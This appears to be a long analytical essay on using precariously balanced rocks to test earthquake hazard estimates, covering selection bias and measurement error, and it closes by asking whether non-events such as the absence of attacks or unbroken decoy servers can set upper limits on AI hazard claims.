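Anderson and Brune imagined a simplified site, also 15 km from the fault, where a magnitude 8 earthquake occurs every 200 years and produces a median acceleration of 0.36 g. With their original scatter around that median, the 10,000-year shaking is about 0.87 g. A 65% cut would reduce it to 0.30 g, but removing all of the scatter would reduce it only to 0.36 g. Less variation between earthquakes could therefore explain most of the cut at such a site, but the average shaking or the rate of earthquakes would also have to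 be lower to explain the rest.

Other rocks suggest that the description of the faults may be part of the problem. Biasi, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Ground Motion Prediction Constraints and Hazard Curve Evaluation in Southern California*, examined UCERF3, a California earthquake forecast that many hazard studies use. They found that its magnitudes for probable earthquakes on the northern San Jacinto fault were inconsistent with the survival of nearby rocks.

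The study of 20 southern California rocks by Rood and colleagues also used UCERF3, but changed only the ground-motion part of the calculation. The team tested NGA-West2, a widely used group of ground-motion models, and found that none was consistent with the survival of all 20 rocks. They removed I14, the model that conflicted with the most rocks. For a return period of 2,475 years, this lowered the mean estimates by only 2% to 7% and narrowed the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile by 10% to 36%.

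These reductions are small partly because the team removed only one model and kept others that also conflicted with some of the rocks. The return period is also shorter than at Lovejoy Buttes, and most of the sites are different. The size of a reduction therefore depends on both the rocks and how analysts use them. Removing one poor model is cautious, but the resulting hazard estimate still conflicts with some of the evidence.

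Mark Petersen, who leads development of the US national hazard model at the US Geological Survey (USGS), responded to the Lovejoy Buttes study in an interview with the journal Science. Live Science reports that he called the results "good data" but thought it was too early to include them in the model update that was about to appear. Few other hazard modellers seem to have commented publicly on the study, so it is hard to say how widely they accept a cut of that size.

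### Boulders that fit the model

In contrast, the glacial boulders of the north-eastern United States conflict little with the national hazard model. In *Precariously balanced rocks in northern New York and Vermont, U.S.A*, McPhillips and Pratt (2024) studied five boulders that appear to be among the most fragile in the region. Forest covers much of the land, so they found candidates through hiking guides, climbers' forums and hobbyists' books about unusual rocks.

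Retreating ice left the boulders in place between 15,000 and 13,000 years ago. Soil could have supported them for part of the time since, but most of their pedestals are high knobs of bedrock where little soil collects. The age of the ice retreat is therefore a better estimate of the boulders' fragility age than it would be in a valley.

McPhillips and Pratt scanned each boulder with a laser, calculated its chance of toppling and compared the results with the 2023 national model. The boulders' survival was generally consistent with the model's median hazard curves. Only the boulder at Blue Ridge Road, in New York, suggested a modest reduction in the hazard estimate.

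The researchers also used the boulders to investigate where faults capable of large earthquakes could be, because few active faults in the eastern United States are known. For each magnitude, they calculated how close an earthquake could be to a boulder without being likely to topple it, and mapped the result as a minimum distance around each site.

According to the Seismological Society of America, the Blue Ridge Road boulder may rule out faults that produce magnitude 7 earthquakes across large parts of the Adirondack Mountains and the southern Lake Champlain valley. The boulders would still allow an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7 in the northern Adirondacks or elsewhere in the valley. They provide information about earthquakes much larger than any recorded in northern New York since the 1940s, the largest of which were between magnitude 5 and 6.

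In *Characterizing Precariously Balanced Rocks (PBRs) in the Eastern United States*, Pratt, Stirling and colleagues (2026) report a pilot study in the Blue Ridge mountains of Virginia, south of the area that the ice sheets covered. They wrapped a wire around the base of each rock to check the outline of the contact in their three-dimensional models. They then put seismometers on the rocks and gently pushed the rocks to measure how fast and in which direction they rocked. Hilltops can amplify shaking, so the team also estimated how much the shape of the ground would increase it.

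The rocks are probably between 20,000 and 40,000 years old. Toppling the two most fragile would take an earthquake of at least magnitude 7.5 in the central Virginia seismic zone, about 160 km away, or about magnitude 7 to 7.5 in the Giles County zone, about 100 km away. No such earthquake appears in the region's written history, which is consistent with the rocks still standing. But the rocks are too far from these zones to show whether smaller damaging earthquakes have occurred there.

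The agreement between rocks and hazard estimates in the east doesn't offset the mismatch in California, because the two regions have different faults and ground-motion models, and the eastern rocks have experienced far fewer strong earthquakes. Still, it is somewhat reassuring that the eastern rocks did not lead to large reductions in estimated hazard, since a method that always did would be suspect.

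### A dam that used the rocks

The clearest practical use of balanced rocks is at the Clyde Dam in New Zealand's South Island. It is the country's largest concrete dam and produces about 6% of its electricity. Engineers designed it in the 1980s for a peak acceleration of 0.54 g. In 2012, a new hazard study gave a preliminary value of 0.96 g for the Safety Evaluation Earthquake, the 10,000-year shaking that the dam must withstand.

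*First-Time Use of Precariously-Balanced Rocks to Constrain Seismic Hazard Estimates* (Stirling, McVerry and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the increase to two changes. Geologists had revised the location of the nearby Dunstan fault, and the new model accounted for the stronger shaking on the block of land above a sloping fault.

An early pilot study, *Use of precariously balanced rocks*, had already found 28 balanced rocks at five sites in the South Island, including three in central Otago, the region around the dam. International reviewers of the 2012 estimate recommended using such rocks to check it, according to geologist Mark Stirling's *A world first for Clyde Dam* in Water Power Magazine.

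Stirling's team studied seven schist rocks on a plateau about 2 km from the dam. University of Otago (2021) reports that the rocks had been fragile for at least 24,000 years and had probably survived at least two earthquakes on the Dunstan fault. Stirling said dating them was the hardest part of the data collection and usually left large uncertainties. The team combined the rocks' fragilities to find the acceleration with a greater than 95% chance of toppling a randomly chosen one, and used this to help set the new design shaking.

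The final value was 0.55 g, 43% below the preliminary estimate and almost identical to the original design value. The university attributes that match to chance. Stirling said that the dam needed no strengthening and that the study showed the authorities that it met modern requirements.

Only part of the 43% reduction came from the rocks. Stirling and colleagues also updated the ground-motion models and added more epistemic uncertainty to the hazard calculation. Their summary does not separate the effects of these changes.

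The rocks' survival for 24,000 years also does not easily rule out the original 0.96 g estimate. If shaking above that level had a return period of 10,000 years and was certain to topple the rocks, there would be about a 9% chance that none had occurred in 24,000 years. The evidence against the estimate is stronger than that figure implies, because weaker, more frequent shaking could also have toppled the rocks. Stirling said it was easy to see in the field that they would not have survived the shaking in the preliminary estimate.

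The owners of the facilities paid for much of this work. Contact Energy, which owns the Clyde Dam, funded the study there, and one of its employees was a co-author. Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns Diablo Canyon, was the main funder of the Double Rock study, and three of the authors worked for the company. Owners can save a lot of money if the hazard estimate is lowered, so independent checks of the fragilities and ages are especially valuable. Rood and colleagues published their data, so other researchers can repeat the Double Rock calculation.

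### Testing New Zealand's national model

When New Zealand replaced its 2010 national hazard model in 2022, the estimated peak acceleration for a 500-year return period more than doubled in the south-eastern North Island. Stirling and Pratt reported in April 2025 that the increase came mainly from new modelling of shaking from the Hikurangi subduction zone, and that faults in the crust above it also contributed.

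They searched the coast for fragile features and chose two sites. At Cape Palliser, they studied a piece of greywacke, a hard sandstone, balanced on a sloping pedestal, and calculated the shaking needed to make it slide and to topple it. At White Rock, they studied thin carbonate slabs that have separated from a large sea stack and could rock until they fall.

The team had not reached a conclusion by then because it was still dating both features with beryllium-10 and chlorine-36. Rejecting an estimate of the 500-year shaking at the 5% level requires a feature that would certainly fall in such shaking and has been fragile for about 1,500 years. Younger features could still put an upper limit on how strongly the last great Hikurangi earthquake shook the coast, if the dates confirm that they are older than the earthquake.

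### Do official hazard maps use balanced rocks?

The US national model does not yet seem to use balanced rocks as an input. Petersen, Shumway and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model* that the model is consistent with the intensities in past ShakeMaps, which map the shaking in individual earthquakes. This check relies on recorded earthquakes, so it can't test estimates for a return period of 10,000 years.

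USGS scientists McPhillips and Pratt compared the rocks with the 2023 model after its release and described the comparison as a preliminary validation. The accompanying data release, *Precariously balanced rock data from northern New York and Vermont, USA*, gives the factor by which each site's hazard curve would have to change. It calls this approach the "current best-practice" for validating hazard curves with balanced rocks and cites the Double Rock study as an example.

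Researchers agreed on a method fairly recently. *Evaluation of seismic hazard models with fragile geologic features*, which summarises the 2019 workshop, noted that two recent studies had used significantly different methods to test hazard models with balanced rocks. A national model would need one method that works at many sites and a rule for deciding how much the rocks at one place should change estimates elsewhere. For a single dam or power plant, analysts can avoid needing such a rule by choosing rocks close by.

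This helps explain why individual facilities have moved faster than national mapping agencies. SCEC's *Workshop on evaluation of seismic hazard models with fragile geologic features* (2022) described the field as having "come of age", because rocks had been used to set the design shaking for the Clyde Dam and were "informing hazard" at Diablo Canyon. The two sites used the method to different degrees. The University of Otago lists Diablo Canyon among the projects where seismologists had explored the method, but says Clyde was the first to use it to set design shaking. No regulator appears to require owners to test their hazard estimates against fragile features.

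Using balanced rocks in official hazard maps could have wide effects, because these maps influence building codes, disaster plans and insurance premiums. According to Live Science, Anna Rood hopes hazard modellers will eventually make rock tests a routine part of their work instead of running them only afterwards. The team's plans include work on the Cascadia subduction zone in the Pacific Northwest, which can produce earthquakes of about magnitude 9.

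Routine testing would require records of many more rocks. SCEC hosts the Precarious Rock Archive, which lists rocks' locations and, where available, estimates of the acceleration that would topple them. Kapri and Meng (2024), in *Expanding a Centralized Fragile Geologic Feature Database for Seismic Hazard Assessment*, extended a database of southern California features to the rest of the state and Nevada. They put records from several sources into a common format and searched more than 3,000 photographs by eye for features.

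Such databases help researchers choose promising rocks, but a hazard test also needs each rock's fragility and age. Sharing the records also raises questions about protecting the rocks, because a visitor who pushes one over can destroy thousands of years of evidence. The 2019 workshop discussed these questions.

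## When does a standing rock mislead?

Researchers can only test rocks that are still standing. If strong shaking toppled most of a site's balanced rocks, they would study the few that survived by luck and wrongly conclude that the shaking had been weak. A rock can also mislead if it stands on unusual ground, if researchers misjudge its fragility or age, or if they apply its evidence to a different time or place.

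### Did researchers find only the lucky ones?

John Freidenfelds, a reader of *American Scientist*, asked in a letter to the magazine whether the conclusions would change if millions of balanced rocks had stood in the area a thousand years ago, so that today's survivors were rare exceptions (Freidenfelds and Purvance, 2007).

Standing rocks may mislead because of how researchers choose them. According to High Country News, Brune and his son Richard searched remote areas with a camera on a remote-controlled aeroplane, and Richard later photographed the Mojave from a Cessna. They picked out several thousand promising rocks. Researchers measure and date only a few such rocks, and they prefer the most fragile ones because those give the tightest limits on past shaking.

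Suppose 50 equally fragile rocks once stood at a site and, if the hazard curve is correct, each had a 5% chance of surviving until today. If each rock fell or survived independently of the others, the chance that at least one survived is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and two or three would survive on average. Someone who tested the hazard curve against one of these survivors and ignored the fallen rocks could easily reject a correct curve.

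This calculation overstates the problem, because rocks at one site go through the same earthquakes, so having 50 of them makes it no more likely that the site escaped strong shaking. It does make it more likely that at least one rock happened to stay up, since whether a rock topples also depends on its own shape, base and orientation.

The table shows how much this matters if damaging episodes occur at random and the rocks respond independently to each one. In every row, any one rock has a 5% chance of surviving.

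| Chance that one episode topples a given rock | Expected number of episodes | Chance that at least one of 50 rocks survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 5% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 24% |
| 50% | 6.0 | 57% |
| 10% | 30 | 85% |

Having 50 rocks makes no difference if every episode is certain to topple all of them, because they then stand or fall together. The result approaches the 92% for rocks that fall independently when each episode topples only a few. Selection is therefore still a serious problem in most rows, even though the rocks experience the same earthquakes.

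Survivorship bias matters much less when a rock's calculated chance of survival is extremely small. The chance that at least one rock survives can't be greater than the number of rocks multiplied by each rock's chance, even if their survival is correlated. At Yucca Mountain, the balanced rock called Len had about a 1 in 10 million chance of surviving under the 1998 hazard curve, using the older estimate of its age. Even if a thousand identical rocks had once stood there, the chance of any surviving would be at most 1 in 10,000. With the minimum age, Len's chance rises to about 2%, and one survivor among 50 such rocks would be unsurprising.

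### What researchers do about it

As Baker and colleagues noted, the roughly 100 features still standing at Yucca Mountain are harder to attribute to luck than a single feature would be. But how much harder depends on how many others fell, and nobody has counted those.

In 2020, Rood and colleagues thought a 5% threshold was suitable partly because they were using only one of their seven rocks to reject hazard curves. They were as confident in the data for that rock as in the data for the others. But the seven were not a random sample, because the team had chosen rocks that were accessible and that they could measure and date well.

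Their dates provide a partial check on selection. The 31 dated surfaces around the rocks were exposed when neighbouring blocks fell away, and none is younger than about 17,000 years. If later earthquakes had brought down many blocks and spared these seven, some of the surfaces should be younger. One fallen block that the team dated is also old, at about 49,000 years. But the 31 samples came from around standing rocks, so they could miss more recent falls elsewhere on the outcrops.

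For Lovejoy Buttes, Rood and colleagues used the joint probability that all five studied rocks survived. This accounts for the rocks having been through the same earthquakes, but not for any rocks that fell. Suppose a site once had 20 equally fragile rocks, and five are still standing. Each rock had a 90% chance of survival under a low-hazard model and a 25% chance under a high-hazard one. If the rocks survived or fell independently, the five survivors alone would favour the low-hazard model by about 600 to 1. But the expected number of survivors is 18 under the low-hazard model and five under the high-hazard model, so the full count favours the high-hazard model.

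### Counting the missing rocks

In reply to Freidenfelds, Purvance argued that if today's precarious rocks were the remnants of an enormous population, similar areas without earthquakes should have huge numbers of them. The team had found no site with that many precarious granite rocks. Sedimentary hoodoos can be packed closely together, but they form differently.

The team had compared sites closer to the San Andreas fault with the Mojave National Preserve, where the rock is similar but the earthquake hazard is very low. Precarious rocks that are relatively hard to topple were about as common in the preserve as 30 km from the fault. The preserve also had many rocks that weak shaking would topple, and these were missing from the sites closer to the fault. This is the pattern to expect if earthquakes have removed the most fragile rocks and left most of the others.

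Purvance described these surveys as preliminary. The counts were so uncertain that the team treated each rock as a separate piece of evidence, but it hoped to include whole populations later.

*Precarious Rock Toppling Accelerations in Southern Nevada and the Eastern Mojave* (Brune, 2008) gives rock counts for Lovejoy Buttes, near the San Andreas fault, and Granite Pediment, in the seismically quiet eastern Mojave. Brune grouped the rocks by slenderness and estimated that they would topple at about 1.3 times the acceleration at which they start rocking.

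| Approximate toppling acceleration | Lovejoy Buttes, rocks per km² | Granite Pediment, rocks per km² | Lovejoy density as a share of Granite Pediment's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 g | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 0.26 g | 0 | 161 | 0% |
| 0.39 g | 48 | 296 | 16% |
| 0.52 g | 150 | 361 | 42% |
| 0.65 g | 228 | 383 | 60% |

If the two sites originally had the same density of rocks, about 16% of those in the 0.39 g group have survived at Lovejoy Buttes. But even the sturdiest group is sparser there, so perhaps fewer rocks formed at that site. Adjusting for this difference raises the share to about 27%. On either estimate, the survivors are a minority, but far more common than the one-in-a-million exceptions Freidenfelds imagined.

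If Lovejoy Buttes had once had the same density of rocks as Granite Pediment, about 86 would have been in the two most fragile groups. None is left, which suggests that the site has at some time shaken hard enough to topple them. A single standing rock gives only an upper limit on past shaking, but a count of rocks can also give a rough lower limit.

The comparison depends on the two sites producing similar rocks. Brune knew of no reason why cracks in the rock would produce far more blocks of one shape than of another, and the counts at Granite Pediment are nearly equal in the three sturdier groups. An earlier project was meant to compare how rocks formed at the two sites. SCEC's *Evolution of precariously balanced rocks (PBRs) in the Mojave desert* reports 58 samples for 2011, but they came from seven rocks, of which one was at Lovejoy Buttes and none were at Granite Pediment.

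Earthquakes may not be responsible for all the missing rocks either. *A simple evolutionary model for fragile geologic features* lists windstorms and people among the other possible causes. The most fragile rocks are the easiest to push over, and the American Scientist article mentions its writers' own attempts when they were younger.

If researchers surveyed every rock in an area, they would no longer depend on hand-picked survivors. *Rapid Assessment of Precariously Balanced Rocks Using UAVs* describes software that could help by identifying rocks in drone images, with the aim of measuring the fragilities of many rocks at a site.

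Selection can also occur between sites. Places far apart don't experience the same shaking, so the survival of their rocks is more nearly independent. If researchers tested one rock at each of 20 independent sites, and each rock had a 5% chance of surviving under a correct model, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would survive and wrongly count against the model. One conflicting site among many is therefore weak evidence against a regional model. The mismatches in southern California are harder to dismiss this way because they involve dozens of rocks along four faults.

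### Does the ground under the rocks shake less?

Rocks are more likely to survive where the ground shakes less than usual, so a search for standing rocks may favour such sites. In 2002, Stirling and colleagues tested this at two sites with balanced rocks in the Mojave Desert. They recorded 56 earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 to 4.8 and compared the peak ground velocities with those at three stations on ordinary rock. They made the comparison separately for five frequency bands between 0.5 and 16 Hz and allowed for each site's distance from the earthquake.

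At frequencies above about 4 Hz, the balanced-rock sites shook slightly more than the ordinary stations, by up to 25% to 50%. Peak ground acceleration depends mainly on these frequencies, so the team concluded that site conditions did not appear to explain why rocks were standing where hazard models predicted high accelerations.

Below about 4 Hz, however, the balanced-rock sites shook less. The team reports a difference of 50% to 250%, which presumably means the ordinary stations recorded 1.5 to 3.5 times as much motion.

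This matters because long pushes topple rocks more effectively than short jolts. The 2 m block in the earlier example topples after a push of 0.26 seconds at 0.6 g, or 0.9 seconds at 0.33 g. If each push is half a back-and-forth cycle, those times correspond to frequencies of about 1.9 and 0.6 Hz, both in the range where the balanced-rock sites shook less.

The test is good evidence that peak accelerations at these sites are not unusually low, but the rocks may have survived partly because long pushes there were weaker. Anooshehpoor and colleagues considered the mix of frequencies in large earthquakes a major source of uncertainty.

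The test also covered only two sites and fairly small earthquakes. A magnitude 8 earthquake produces much more low-frequency motion, and its waves come from a long stretch of the fault rather than a small patch, so recordings of small earthquakes may not show how the sites respond to a large one.

Analysts can reduce this problem by using recordings made at the rock's site to calculate the hazard for that ground. A survival test then compares the rock with the shaking it should have experienced. If the site is unusually quiet, its rocks are still good evidence about the hazard there, but less useful for other places.

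### How measurement errors reject a good model

A rock's chance of survival depends on its calculated toppling rate multiplied by its fragility age. Overestimating either one makes survival seem less likely than it was.

Suppose that at a given site, shaking becomes four times as common when its strength is halved. If researchers think a rock will topple at two-thirds of the acceleration actually needed, they will overestimate its rate of toppling by a factor of 2.25. A rock with a 26% chance of survival will then appear to have only a 5% chance. Overestimating the strength of shaking at the site by 50% would have the same effect.

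Choosing the most fragile rock makes this kind of error more likely. Suppose seven rocks are equally fragile, but each estimate has an independent error as large as the uncertainty Rood and colleagues assumed for DRW1, their most fragile rock. On average, the rock that looks weakest will seem to topple at about two-thirds of the acceleration actually needed to topple it. The effect is smaller if the rocks clearly differ in shape, as they do at Double Rock, or if the errors are similar for all of them.

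Photographs can locate points on a rock's surface to within about 1%, but much of the uncertainty comes from the hidden contact with its pedestal. In *Case Study Evaluation of the Interface Geometry on Fragility*, Wittich and Saifullah (2019) modelled the contacts of southern Californian rocks at different levels of detail to measure how much this changes the rocks' predicted fragility.

The mechanical properties of the contact also matter. Saifullah and Wittich (2022), in *Fragility of precariously balanced rocks*, compared shake-table tests of a granite rock with simulations using three values for contact stiffness, and found that the choice of stiffness accounted for much of the uncertainty in whether the rock would fall. In the later study by Chen and colleagues, stiffness had no consistent effect on stability. The two results may be compatible, because changing the stiffness could alter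 many individual outcomes without making falls more common overall.

Other simplifications make the test more cautious. In 2020, Rood's team modelled its rocks as flat cross-sections. The team says shake-table experiments show that this generally underestimates how much a real rock will move, so the rocks may have been more fragile than calculated.

Errors in age can be even larger. The usual assumption of 10,000 years is about ten times the age of the youngest rock that Rood and colleagues dated in southern California. If an analyst had assumed 10,000 years and calculated a 5% chance that this rock would survive, the correct figure would have been about 74%.

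Smaller errors can also combine. If researchers underestimate the acceleration needed to topple a rock by a third and think it has been fragile for twice as long as it has, they could calculate a 5% chance of survival when the true chance was 51%. A result just below the threshold is therefore weak evidence unless researchers know both quantities well. Matt-cubed at Yucca Mountain has a much larger margin. Even with its minimum age, the 1998 hazard would have to fall by a factor of 6.4 to give it a 5% chance of survival, so correcting a 2.25-fold overestimate of its toppling rate would still leave its chance below 5%.

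### Earthquakes that come in clusters

A hazard curve gives long-term average rates, but a standing rock is evidence about only one period, which Baker and colleagues call a "single window of time". Their formula assumes that each year is independent, but real earthquakes may cluster, with long quiet spells between clusters. A rock that became fragile during a quiet spell could survive even if the long-term rate is correct.

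Suppose a site has, on average, three earthquakes certain to topple a rock in a period as long as the rock's fragility age. If the earthquakes are independent, the rock has a 5% chance of surviving. If they always come in groups of three, only one group is expected in that period, and the chance rises to 37%. Regularly spaced earthquakes would lower the chance below 5%, because long gaps would be rarer than they are between independent earthquakes.

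Clustering matters less if a rock has been through many earthquakes. Geologists don't know how regularly the Hosgri fault ruptures, for example. But *Earthquake hazard assessment evaluated by fragile geologic features in coastal Central California* notes that the fault moves fast enough that the rocks at Double Rock have almost certainly been through several large earthquakes nearby.

At Yucca Mountain, where large earthquakes are much rarer, a quiet spell more plausibly explains why the balanced rocks survived. Rocks that became fragile after the largest known earthquake, about 77,000 years ago, may not have experienced a comparable one. The 12.8-million-year-old cavities are much better evidence about the long-term rate.

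### When past rates no longer apply

A rock's survival limits the average rate of damaging shaking during its fragility age, but the present rate may be different. If a rock has been fragile for 20,000 years, the usual upper limit on the rate of shaking certain to topple it is about once in 6,700 years. But if the nearby fault was inactive for the first 15,000 of those years, the rock has been tested for only 5,000 years, and the present rate could be as high as once in 1,700 years.

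Fragile features are stronger evidence against high hazard estimates where faults have become less active since the features formed. The cavities at Yucca Mountain, for example, formed when the faults there were far more active than they are now.

Even if a fault's long-term earthquake rate is steady, the hazard can change as strain builds up. An engineer may need to know the chance of strong shaking in the next 50 years, which could be higher than average if the fault has not ruptured for a long time. A rock that has stood for 10,000 years can't show where the fault is in its present cycle.

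Evidence about how hard each earthquake shakes the ground is less sensitive to timing. If a rock has survived 50 large earthquakes, the limit of about 6% on its chance of toppling in each one holds whether they were evenly spaced or clustered. That limit should also apply to the next earthquake if it resembles the earlier ones. It would be less reliable if, for example, the next rupture jumped between two faults in a way none of the earlier ones had.

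### From a rock outcrop to a city

No balanced boulder can form on the soft sediment beneath much of Los Angeles, so researchers have to apply evidence from the surrounding hills.

In Imperial College London's *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for Los Angeles*, Anna Rood says that the Lovejoy Buttes results have implications for hazard assessment in greater Los Angeles. That is reasonable, but how much the city's hazard estimate should fall depends on why the original estimate for Lovejoy Buttes was too high.

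If San Andreas earthquakes release less energy as strong shaking than the model assumes, the model would overestimate shaking in Los Angeles too. If the waves weaken unusually on their way to Lovejoy Buttes, or the ground there responds unusually weakly, a lower estimate may not be justified anywhere else. The rocks alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Los Angeles also has other faults. Suppose the San Andreas accounts for 40% of the rate at which shaking exceeds some level at a building there. Even if the rocks showed that the fault's contribution should be 90% lower, the total rate would fall by only 36%.

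The evidence from Double Rock is easier to apply to the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant because the two sites are very similar. The limits that Anderson and colleagues describe on the variability of shaking can help improve ground-motion models used elsewhere, but a city still needs its own estimate of how its sediments respond.

### Five conditions for a useful limit

A feature's survival provides a reliable upper limit on a hazard if all of the following are true:

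1. Researchers know how likely the feature was to fail at each level of shaking, and the test allows for the remaining uncertainty.
2. They know how long the feature has been about as fragile as it is now.
3. The process that produces the hazard has stayed stable enough for past rates to apply to the period of interest, and the feature's lifetime is long enough to average out clusters and quiet spells.
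4. The analysis accounts for selection, either by counting the features that failed or by showing that the survivor's chance was too small for even a large original population to explain.
5. The feature has been exposed to the same hazard as the place or case at issue, or researchers can justify a correction for the differences.

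## Could non-events or practical limits bound claims about AI hazards?

Informed people disagree widely about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), so evidence that could rule out the highest estimates would be as useful there as in seismology. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between AI hazards and balanced rocks, so critics have not yet had a chance to find faults in the one made here.

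Researchers who model AI risk have already borrowed other tools from engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes two from the nuclear industry. A fault tree starts with an accident, such as damage to a reactor core, and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure and works forward to the possible outcomes. Both need a probability at each branch. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), these probabilities are hard to get for AI because there is little historical data and realistic tests are impractical.

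An upper limit is also useful only against a claim that gives a rate. A hazard curve gives one, so a rock that is still balanced can contradict it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI more powerful than people would kill everyone. The essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises them for offering no theory that data could falsify. Non-events can't test their argument because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, but that doesn't make it wrong.

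For claims about AI hazards that imply a rate, a limit might come from the absence of attacks so far, targets that nobody has broken, the physics of computing, or practical obstacles such as laboratory skill. Each has to meet the same conditions as a balanced rock: a known fragility, a known period of exposure, a stable hazard, no hidden selection, and a good match to the case in dispute.

### Four years without an attack

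OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Leaving aside armies' use of AI to choose targets, no mass-casualty attack that depended on a chatbot's help, such as the release of a pathogen, appears to be publicly known since then. Four years with no events give a 95% upper limit of about 0.75 attacks a year (3 divided by 4 years). This record therefore contradicts only estimates of at least one attack every 16 months or so. An alarming rate of 1 in 100 per year would still give a 96% chance of four years without an attack.

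Even that weak limit is too strict, because more people use AI each year and the models can do more. If exposure to the hazard grows by a factor g each year, the last T years are worth less than T years at today's level:

equivalent years = (1 − g^(−T)) / ln g

| Yearly growth in exposure | What four years are worth at today's level | Upper limit on today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 years | 0.75 a year |
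| Twofold | 1.4 years | 2.2 a year |
| Threefold | 0.9 years | 3.3 a year |
| Tenfold | 0.4 years | 6.9 a year |

While this growth continues, waiting longer does little to tighten the limit. If exposure doubles every year, even an endless record without an event is equivalent to only 1.44 years of observation at the current exposure, so the upper limit on the current rate never falls below about 2.1 events a year. By contrast, a balanced rock becomes better evidence with every millennium it stands, because the nearby fault's behavior changes little over that time.

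The right measure of exposure is also uncertain. The number of users may matter less than how long models have been capable enough to materially help an attacker. That period corresponds to a rock's fragility age. If models reached that point six months ago, only those six months count, and the limit is about 6 attacks a year.

The same problem weakens a common argument that the next AI models will be safe because people worried about earlier ones and those proved safe. A boulder that stayed standing through ten magnitude 6 earthquakes could still topple in a magnitude 8, and the safety of earlier models is similarly weak evidence about much more capable ones.

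Trenches across the San Andreas fault show roughly how many large earthquakes a nearby rock has survived, but no one outside the security services has a count of serious attempts to carry out an attack with AI's help. If 20 groups had tried and all had failed, the chance of success in each attempt would probably be below 14%. If nobody has tried, the absence of attacks is no evidence about that chance.

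*Dark Speculation* (2025) treats this as a general weakness of relying on history. It divides possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. In its mathematical model, estimates based only on the last group are systematically biased. It recommends that analysts keep developing new scenarios and estimating the losses each would cause. This could correct an estimate that is too low, but the scenarios come from experts' judgement and so, unlike a balanced rock, are not an independent check on it.

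### Would anyone be left to notice?

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimating the risk of such events from history will give too low a figure. They list AI among the human-made risks but deal mainly with natural ones, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

In their simplest example, an eruption has a probability P of happening in some past period, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. Among the histories in which people exist to look back, the share that include an eruption is:

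PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the share is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. Taking 9% as the probability of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, and that factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that history can't justify any confidence about events that would certainly end humanity.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence, because survival itself suggests that the rate is low. Suppose the chance of extinction is either 1% or 50% per century, and both seem equally likely at first. Humanity would have a 90% chance of lasting ten centuries at the lower rate and a 0.1% chance at the higher one, so its survival favours the lower rate by more than 900 to 1. Thomas argues that this effect cancels the bias from missing catastrophes, so the observed frequency in a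 long record is a good guide to the true rate, as it is for a long series of coin tosses.

The disagreement is about whether a rock's survival counts as evidence or is only a condition for studying it. In Thomas's analogy, a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Testing a hazard curve against rocks chosen because they are still standing resembles studying the centenarians.

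Thomas's argument is better because it accounts for everything people know, including that they exist. *Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches a similar conclusion, but with less confidence, because so many capable people accept the original argument.

The dispute makes little difference to the AI record so far. An attack that killed thousands would leave billions of people to report it, so Q would be almost 1 and there would be no bias to correct. The shadow would apply to a catastrophe that killed everyone, but even if Thomas is right about that case, four years of survival give only the weak limits in the table.

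### What attackers did to decoy servers

Computer security has a closer analogue to a balanced rock in the honeypot, a decoy server that researchers put online to attract attackers. If the honeypot has a known weakness and nobody breaks in despite many attempts, the attackers probably lack a method that works on it.

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, provided a test of such claims. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to help develop working attacks. News of the flaws leaked before the patch came out on 21 October, and many people expected attackers to take over huge numbers of websites.

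Several kinds of decoy recorded the attacks. Those in the network described in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) only imitate a server, and they received the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the patch. They registered attacks as a seismoscope registers shaking, but no attack could succeed on them, so their survival is not evidence of how strong the attacks were.

GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts by 28 October on a network that included vulnerable machines. It confirmed two break-ins, but both came from the same address, 88 minutes apart, so they are closer to one observation than two.

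Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 break-ins on decoys deliberately configured to be easy to attack. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, Karimi warned that these proved the attacks were real but did not prove that they worked reliably everywhere. As of the afternoon of 26 October, no one had reported widespread exploitation. Greig (2026) had found a likely reason three days earlier in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. Experts thought most of the published attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

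So the easiest targets fell while most ordinary websites survived. Similarly, the most fragile boulders at Lovejoy Buttes are gone, but many sturdier ones remain. It takes both the fallen and the surviving targets to give a rough range for what attackers could do in late October.

Decoys can also register a mass attack. WordPress, which runs on PHP, patched a different flaw on 17 July 2026, and the first probe reached ELLIO's decoys the next morning. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* (2026) counts more than 11,500 sessions across 700 sensors, as attackers progressed from probing to trying to copy databases and create administrator accounts. It describes this as mass exploitation less than 48 hours after the patch. The few successes in October are more informative because similar instruments had detected so much activity in July.

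Even so, the PHP case sets only a loose limit, partly because the targets changed during the test. Site owners began installing the patch on 21 October, and the survival of a patched server is not evidence about attacks on unpatched ones. Many sites therefore provided useful evidence for only days.

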